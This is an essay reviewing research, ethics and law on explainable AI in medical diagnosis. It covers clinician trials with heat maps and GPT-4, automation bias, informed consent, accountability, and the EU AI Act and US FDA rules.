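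One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of its heat maps, which highlights the patient's bones instead of the lungs because low bone density is a sign of age. The fault was quite clear from the map, and a doctor who asked what bones had to do with pneumonia should have ignored the prediction.

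| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from an accuracy of 73.0% without a model. Adding heat maps to the biased model appeared to raise accuracy by about 2 points, but the true effect could be anything from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. The heat maps may therefore have given some protection, but even a 7.2-point gain would not make up for the accuracy lost by using the biased model. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that a clinician has to understand what an explanation is communicating. Some participants may not have realised that colour over the bones was a sign of a problem with the model.

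Heat maps may not add much to a good model's predictions either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with a model's predictions, and 88.5% accurate with heat maps as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

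A study by Gaube and colleagues had a better result. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, physicians diagnosed X-rays more accurately when the advice came with a mark on the area that determined the prediction. These physicians were not specialists in reading X-rays, so the mark may have helped by showing them where to look. That would not necessarily help them notice when the model is wrong.

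### Doctors working with a language model

Doctors can ask a language model for as many explanations as they like. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to diagnose up to six cases. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The score therefore measured how well the physicians compared explanations and whether they found the right one.

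The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own, using instructions that the researchers had refined. Inexperience may partly explain why the physicians gained so little from the model, since 14 of the 50 had used one at most once. Goh and colleagues suggest training physicians to write better prompts, or building good prompts into hospital software.

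Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried the second suggestion with the same cases and scoring scheme. They gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse each case independently, then combine its analysis with the clinician's, show where the two disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians, those who saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own scored 85% on average. The others gave their own analysis first and averaged 75%, which rose to 82% after they saw GPT-4's.

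This system also gave clinicians five diagnoses, but with the evidence for and against each. That is closer to inference to the best explanation than a ranked list is. No group saw GPT-4's list without the criticism, so we can't tell how much the criticism contributed. The clinicians who answered first also had a second chance to think about each case, which might have improved some answers even without a model.

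Everett and colleagues published the final version of the study in 2026. When clinicians answered before consulting GPT-4, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the consultation and fell in 8%. GPT-4 also did not analyse the cases independently, although it was instructed to. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of a clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had been given them, compared with 3% if it had not. Lopez and colleagues' advice to get the model's list before sharing one's own therefore seems sound for this system too.

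A trial in Pakistan found a much larger benefit. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) trained physicians to use language models, then gave only some of them access to one. Among the 58 who finished, those with access scored 71.4% on average and those without scored 42.6%. Because both groups were trained, the trial shows the benefit of access for trained physicians but can't show whether the training contributed to it. The physicians without access also scored far lower than those in the American trials, so they had more room to improve.

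Even so, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together. Most of these trials fit that pattern, though in Everett and colleagues' trial the model's lead over the clinicians who used it could be due to chance.

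### When the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues which shows that doctors can do much worse with a model's help when they don't recognise its mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

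| Radiologists | Mammograms graded correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong.

Training does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with physicians who had completed a course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, the course lasted 20 hours, and 44 physicians then diagnosed six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o if they wished, and about 70% did. The researchers planted serious mistakes in the suggestions given to one group, and that group scored significantly lower than the group whose suggestions had no errors.

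Warnings may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. About half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light. Three other language models supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher.

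These warnings showed the physicians how much to trust a recommendation but didn't explain the diagnosis. The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the lights. The lights may also work less well outside the trial, because other models may detect errors planted by researchers more easily than errors those models would make themselves.

Explanations can even make over-reliance worse. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment by Xu and colleagues on skin disease. Every type of explanation tested made laypeople more accurate at judging whether moles were cancerous, largely because they deferred to the model. Explanations written by a language model were especially persuasive. This is the same kind of improvement as in the invented example of 100 cases, and accuracy would fall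 instead if the model were usually wrong.

### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians generally say they want explanations. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied a tool that recommends whether to admit cancer patients with Covid-19 to hospital. Of 23 health professionals, 20 wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was.

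The professionals then judged five patients with only the tool's score and five more with feature scores and a chart of earlier patients. The explanations did not significantly change their trust, satisfaction or sense of understanding the tool. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect. Everyone also saw the cases in the same order, so the study cannot separate any effect of the explanations from the effect of practice.

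*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of explanation on 39 nurses and physicians. The model predicted which hospital patients were likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Clinicians saw feature scores, counterfactual explanations and rules stating which readings were enough to trigger the model's alarm. All three increased their reported trust and understanding, and feature scores increased them most. Nearly half preferred to see several kinds together.

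Developers can learn from this which explanations clinicians like, but not whether those explanations help them. All five patients were invented and at high risk, so nobody had to recognise a false alarm. An explanation that increases trust does harm when the alarm is false. In one example, the strongest feature was the amount of oxygen the patient was receiving. A nurse may accept that explanation easily because she already knew the patient needed oxygen, in which case she learns little from it.

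In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight specialists to rate explanations that resembled a differential diagnosis. The explanations covered ten patients who had briefly lost consciousness. The cause could be epilepsy, fainting or a seizure with psychological causes. One type of explanation gave two findings in favour of the diagnosis, another described changes that would have led to each of the other diagnoses, and a third gave reasons for ruling the others out.

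The third kind answers Lipton's question of why the patient has this disease rather than that one. But the ratings cannot show whether doctors value an accurate account of the model. When the software picked out a finding that the medical experts did not consider relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with one the experts did consider relevant. This made the explanations more sensible, but it hid the kind of evidence that would have shown a doctor that something was wrong with the model.

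Ratings are a poor guide to benefit in other studies too. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rated all three formats about equally helpful, but the formats affected their accuracy quite differently. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 97% of the clinicians who answered first said that GPT-4's recommendations had increased their confidence, but their main decisions improved in only 36% of cases.

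Information about how uncertain a model's advice is is one thing that clinicians ask for and that also seems to help them. In Wysocki and colleagues' study, more clinicians wanted this information than any other, and the warnings about ChatGPT's reliability gave physicians something similar. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about AI confidently giving wrong answers. One surgeon feared that junior doctors would not feel able to question such an answer, and Dratsch and colleagues' results for inexperienced radiologists suggest that this fear is justified.

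### Whether doctors refuse unexplained advice

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argued that doctors may ignore an accurate model if they cannot understand it. But in experiments where some doctors saw advice without an explanation, many followed it. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study followed a correct diagnosis given without an explanation between 81% and 90% of the time. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, a biased model shown without heat maps lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, which could not have happened unless many of them had acted on its predictions. Eleven of the 23 professionals in Wysocki and colleagues' study said that the score on the model's coloured bar was enough to convince them to accept or reject a recommendation.

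Doctors are therefore often willing to act without an explanation they can understand, at least in experiments, and sometimes they are too willing. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' study made poor use of a very accurate model, but this isn't evidence that opacity put them off, because they could have asked GPT-4 for its reasons at any time. Hatherley and colleagues could still be right about particular models or hospitals. We can't tell from these results whether doctors *ought* to act on unexplained advice.

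### From written cases to patients

Nearly all these experiments used written cases, so every doctor saw the same patient, the researchers knew the right answer, and planted errors harmed nobody. But someone had already questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to write down. For the man with the cough, a written summary would probably include the ten kilograms he has lost, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to think of asking. GPT-4 scored 92% in Goh and colleagues' trial on the easier task of diagnosing from a written summary, and those researchers warn against using the score to argue for letting models diagnose alone.

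The researchers also decide how often the model is wrong. Half of the recommendations in the trial of warnings contained serious errors, as did 12 of the last 40 suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study. A doctor who meets an error only once in a hundred cases might rely on the model more than a volunteer would. But she might also be more careful, because a mistake would hurt her own patient. Researchers can't determine which effect is stronger from experiments with written cases.

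Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, also argue that the usual measures (trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the model's own task) often fail to show when a system is useful to clinicians. For instance, a doctor might reject a model's diagnosis but order a valuable test because of it, and a study that counted only agreement would record no benefit.

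A few studies come closer to clinical practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the physician was still asking questions. The study also found signs of over-reliance, so the problem is not confined to written cases.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, some of whom talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers looked for signs that specialists had adopted the chatbot's assessments. A program used to identify which patients had talked to the chatbot, based on the specialists' notes, did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is some evidence against over-reliance, but the notes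 would also look alike if the specialists had ignored the chatbot, or if it had only suggested what they would have written anyway.

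## Explaining the decision to the patient and answering for it

The experiments with written cases ended when the doctor named a diagnosis. In a hospital, she then has to discuss it with the patient, who may ask why she thinks he has tuberculosis and whether he needs months of drugs. If the treatment harms him, she may also have to defend her decision in court.

### What a patient needs to know before agreeing

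Informed consent means that a patient agrees to a test or treatment after the doctor has told them what they need to know to decide. Da Silva (2023) writes in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that many countries require doctors to disclose the risks and benefits of the treatment they recommend and of the alternatives. If nobody knows how the treatment works, doctors don't have to say so. Shared decision-making is more demanding because the doctor and patient choose together, based on a common understanding of the medical evidence and of the patient's beliefs and values.

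Keeling and Nyrup point out in *Explainable Machine Learning, Patient Autonomy, and Clinical Reasoning* that an opaque model can keep the rationale for a diagnosis and the values behind a recommendation out of the doctor's conversation with the patient. Most medical ethicists think a patient should understand that rationale before consenting to treatment.

The treatment threshold shows how values get in. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% probability of disease. If the benefit of treating the disease is three times the harm of treating someone without it, the threshold is 25%, and the model recommends treatment. But this patient dreads the side effects and counts the harm as equal to the benefit. His threshold is

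H/(H + B) = 1/(1 + 1) = 50%,

so by his own values he should not have the treatment yet. If the screen shows only the word "treat", he never gets to make that choice. The doctor can give it back to him if she knows the probability and what the developers assumed about harms and benefits. They could tell her both without anyone knowing how the model arrived at 40%.

The rationale is harder to give. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) list questions a patient might reasonably ask: Why do you think I have this disease? What alternatives did you consider? What did the AI advise, and why did you follow it? My neighbour has the same symptoms, so why did her doctor say it was something else? (Ploug's co-author is Søren Holm, not the Holm who distinguished the Explanation View from the Validation View.)

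Ploug and Holm borrow the philosopher John Passmore's idea that an explanation has to supply what the person asking doesn't already know. An adult who asks why Jones died learns nothing from "All men are mortal". A list of the features that raised a model's score can be just as unhelpful. The question about the neighbour is contrastive, and most models do not explicitly compare rival diseases, whereas a doctor who diagnoses by inference to the best explanation has already done so. LIME and Shapley values can describe single predictions, contrary to Ploug and Holm's claim that the usual tools describe how a model works in general and not why it gave a particular output. But a patient who learned that his fever had added 20 points to a score would still not know why his doctor had ruled out pneumonia.

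Most of these questions are therefore for the doctor to answer, and she can do so if she has her own reasons for the decision. If she is relying only on the model's score, she can tell the patient little more than how often the model is right.

Should the doctor mention the model if the patient doesn't ask? Da Silva thinks doctors should probably disclose a model's opacity, as they would with a new drug that nobody understands. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that doctors have no duty to disclose their use of machine learning. He warns that requiring disclosure could even harm patients by helping others avoid accountability for using a system badly. A hospital might, for instance, point to a form the patient had signed. This is a good reason not to let disclosure count as a waiver, but a weaker reason to say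 nothing. A doctor whose main evidence is the model's tuberculosis score can hardly explain honestly why she suspects tuberculosis without mentioning the score.

### What to explain at each stage

Keeling and Nyrup argue that we need to know how clinical reasoning works before we can say what needs explaining, to whom, how and when. They defend a broadly Peircean account of that reasoning. Stanley and Nyrup had earlier used an account of this kind to distinguish proposing a diagnosis from pursuing or accepting it.

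On a Peircean account, a model's output is one contribution to a longer diagnostic inquiry, and different people need different explanations as that inquiry goes on. The doctor therefore has to explain more than how the model produced its output. That would be the only question left if diagnosis were a single step from findings to a label, because a model could take that step.

When the score first puts tuberculosis on the list for the man with the cough, the doctor has to explain why he should give a sputum sample. She can say that the disease is dangerous and infectious and that the test is harmless, which is true whatever produced the score. When the result comes back, he needs to know what it means. Before he starts the drugs, he needs to know what they may do to him and why she now believes he has tuberculosis and not pneumonia or cancer. By then the sputum result should be her main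 evidence. The hospital's engineers need an explanation of the model itself, but perhaps only months later, if they notice too many false alarms from one scanner.

This seems right for diagnoses that a doctor can go on to test. It helps less when the inquiry ends with the model's output, as when an opaque program ranks breast cancer treatments that nobody has compared in a trial. The patient has to choose an operation before any later result could replace the ranking.

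### Diseases without a known cause

Blackman and Veerapen reply that patients already consent to treatment without knowing why they are ill. Doctors call a disease idiopathic when nobody knows its cause. Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that as many as two in three patients have some symptom that their doctors never explain in biological terms. Doctors also make some diagnoses by exclusion, after ruling out the alternatives. Blackman and Veerapen found no ethicists who objected to consent in either situation, and suspect a double standard.

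They also pose a dilemma about treatments that a model recommends. If the doctor has other knowledge to weigh against the recommendation, she can explain her own plan to the patient, with or without an explanation from the model. If she has none, she cannot assess the model's explanation anyway and has to rely on the model's track record.

The comparison with idiopathic disease confuses not knowing what caused a disease with not knowing the grounds for diagnosing it. In idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a patient's lungs become scarred for no known reason, but the doctor can show him the scarring on a scan. With the tuberculosis score, the cause of the disease is known, but nobody can tell the patient what in the X-ray points to it. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can also give her grounds, since she can say which diseases she ruled out and how. The dilemma is slightly overstated too, because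 a doctor who knew nothing else about the choice of treatment could still see that a recommendation based on the make of scanner was worthless.

Blackman and Veerapen are right that valid consent does not require a known cause. Consent seems to require some account of the grounds for the diagnosis, which can include a statement such as "this test is right about nine times in ten in patients like you". One author they quote adds that an explanation can give patients some dignity when the news is upsetting and make them less likely to deny it. That is a reason for doctors to explain as much as they can, but it would be a poor reason to withhold an accurate diagnosis.

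### Public legitimacy

Some philosophers think that institutions owe people explanations whether or not individual patients want them. They draw on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which roughly means that those who exercise power over people must give reasons that those people could reasonably accept. Da Silva discusses a version that Jocelyn Maclure published in 2021:

1. A decision that affects people's vital interests is legitimate only if the reasons for it are open to public scrutiny.
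2. Medical decisions affect people's vital interests.
3. Nobody can give such reasons for the output of an opaque model.
4. Therefore, organisations should have a legal duty to be able to explain the outputs they act on.

London and others say that doctors often can't explain their decisions either. Maclure replies that courts, appeals and official reviews make up for individuals' imperfect reasoning by demanding reasons and correcting mistakes, and that nothing comparable exists for opaque models.

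Da Silva replies that if the argument requires reasons based on how the model works, it has the same difficulties as earlier arguments for explainability, since nobody demands the equivalent for lithium. If it instead requires reasons for allowing hospitals to use the model, existing institutions can provide them. Researchers test the model in trials that an ethics board has approved, and a regulator reviews its safety and effectiveness. In a public health system, officials may compare its costs and benefits with those of the alternatives. Professional guidelines and the law of negligence then limit what doctors do with it. Da Silva admits that some products skip some of these stages and that the evidence regulators accept is often weak, but the same is true of drugs. The remedy is to strengthen the reviews, which a ban on opaque models would not do.

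Da Silva extends this to rationing, using a standard proposed by Norman Daniels and James Sabin. Decisions about who gets scarce treatment should be public, rest on relevant reasons and be open to appeal, and regulations should guarantee all three. Da Silva thinks hospitals can meet this standard with an opaque model. The appeal requirement is the difficult one. Suppose a model ranks a woman second for the only free dialysis machine. She can read that the model is accurate on average, but she has no way to show that it went wrong in her case, which she must do to win her appeal.

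Blackman and Veerapen reject a general requirement of explainability, but they accept that it would be unfair to leave such decisions to an opaque model alone. They think it is enough if a person makes the decision and treats the model as one source of advice. That person would need reasons beyond the ranking, or the appeal would be a formality. Da Silva's reply is therefore more convincing about diagnosis than about rationing, because a sputum test can show that the model was wrong about a diagnosis, while usually no later test shows who should have had the machine.

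### Whether a doctor can be responsible

People are usually responsible for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, that they were risking it. This seems to create a problem for doctors who use opaque models. Some authors whom Blackman and Veerapen quote fear that a doctor could lose in court whether or not she followed the model. If she followed a wrong output, the patient's injury would look like proof that she should have rejected it, and if she rejected a right one, she could not say what had seemed wrong with it.

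In the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra distinguishes three meanings of "accountability": being responsible, behaving well, and providing redress to people who have been harmed. Mishra argues that doctors can use models accountably without explanations.

For the first two, we can ask what the doctor could have found out. Suppose the tuberculosis model had been responding to a mark left by one scanner, and nobody knew. A doctor who isolated the man and tested his sputum because of the score did nothing wrong, but one who gave him months of drugs because of the score alone is to blame, although she understood the model's workings no worse than the first doctor did. In a similar example, Da Silva says that a clinician who uses a model on a group of patients for whom nobody has validated it should be liable for the harm, whether or not anyone understands why it works for some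 groups and not for others.

A doctor can be responsible for relying on a model whose workings she could not examine, because she could examine its record, how similar her patient was to those it was tested on, and how much harm a mistake would do. She is not responsible for a hidden fault that no reasonable check would have revealed. Blackman and Veerapen similarly want courts to judge how the doctor reached her decision, since good decisions sometimes turn out badly. They compare opaque models to clinical guidelines, which doctors follow although about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. This comparison is too favorable to the models, because guidelines often mark which recommendations rest only on opinion.

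In their review, they also imagine two patients harmed by the same faulty reasoning, one whose doctor used a readable model and one whose doctor used an opaque one. They argue that if we blame the first doctor more, readability must matter to accountability. We probably would blame her more, because she could have noticed the fault. But that means only that a doctor is more responsible when she uses a readable model. With an opaque model, more of the responsibility falls on the developers who tested it and the hospital that bought it.

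When a patient seeks redress, a court has to find out who was at fault. One view in the review is that expert witnesses would learn more from the model's parameters, training data and test results than from software-generated explanations.

### European law

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, one reason for the law is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. But the Act does not ban opaque systems. Most medical AI will count as high-risk, and Article 13 requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's characteristics, including its accuracy and known limitations, but they must describe its ability to provide information that explains its output only "where applicable".

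Freyer and colleagues (2024) read the Act as requiring medical decision support either to be explainable from the start or to come with post hoc explanations. The wording seems to require less. A hospital could arguably interpret a tuberculosis score correctly if it knew the score's likelihood ratio and that the model had seen only the X-ray. Technical standards may eventually settle the question, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

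None of this binds the makers of diagnostic devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Freshfields, the rules now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028.

Article 86 gives patients a more direct right, but only for a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage but not diagnosis in general. The high-risk rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. If a decision made using one of these systems seriously affects a patient, and the patient believes it has harmed their health, safety or rights, they can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation need not describe how the model works inside. Lawyers still dispute whether the older data-protection regulation gives a right to an explanation at all, because the phrase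 appears only in a non-binding recital.

### American law

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies. It must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

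The tuberculosis model fails the first condition because it reads X-rays, so it is a device no matter how good its explanations are. Its makers can still sell it if they satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective. American law therefore requires a model to have a reviewable basis only when its makers want an exemption.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The new version advises suppliers to describe in plain language what information the software uses, the general logic behind its recommendations, what data the developers used to build it and how they validated it. Under the 2022 version, software counted as a device if it gave one answer instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the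 software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition requires a justification that the doctor can check, but not a faithful account of what produced the output. A language model that works only from written findings might meet this condition by giving sound medical reasons for suspecting tuberculosis, even if something else determined its answer. The doctor would still have to check the patient's record for findings that the model left out.
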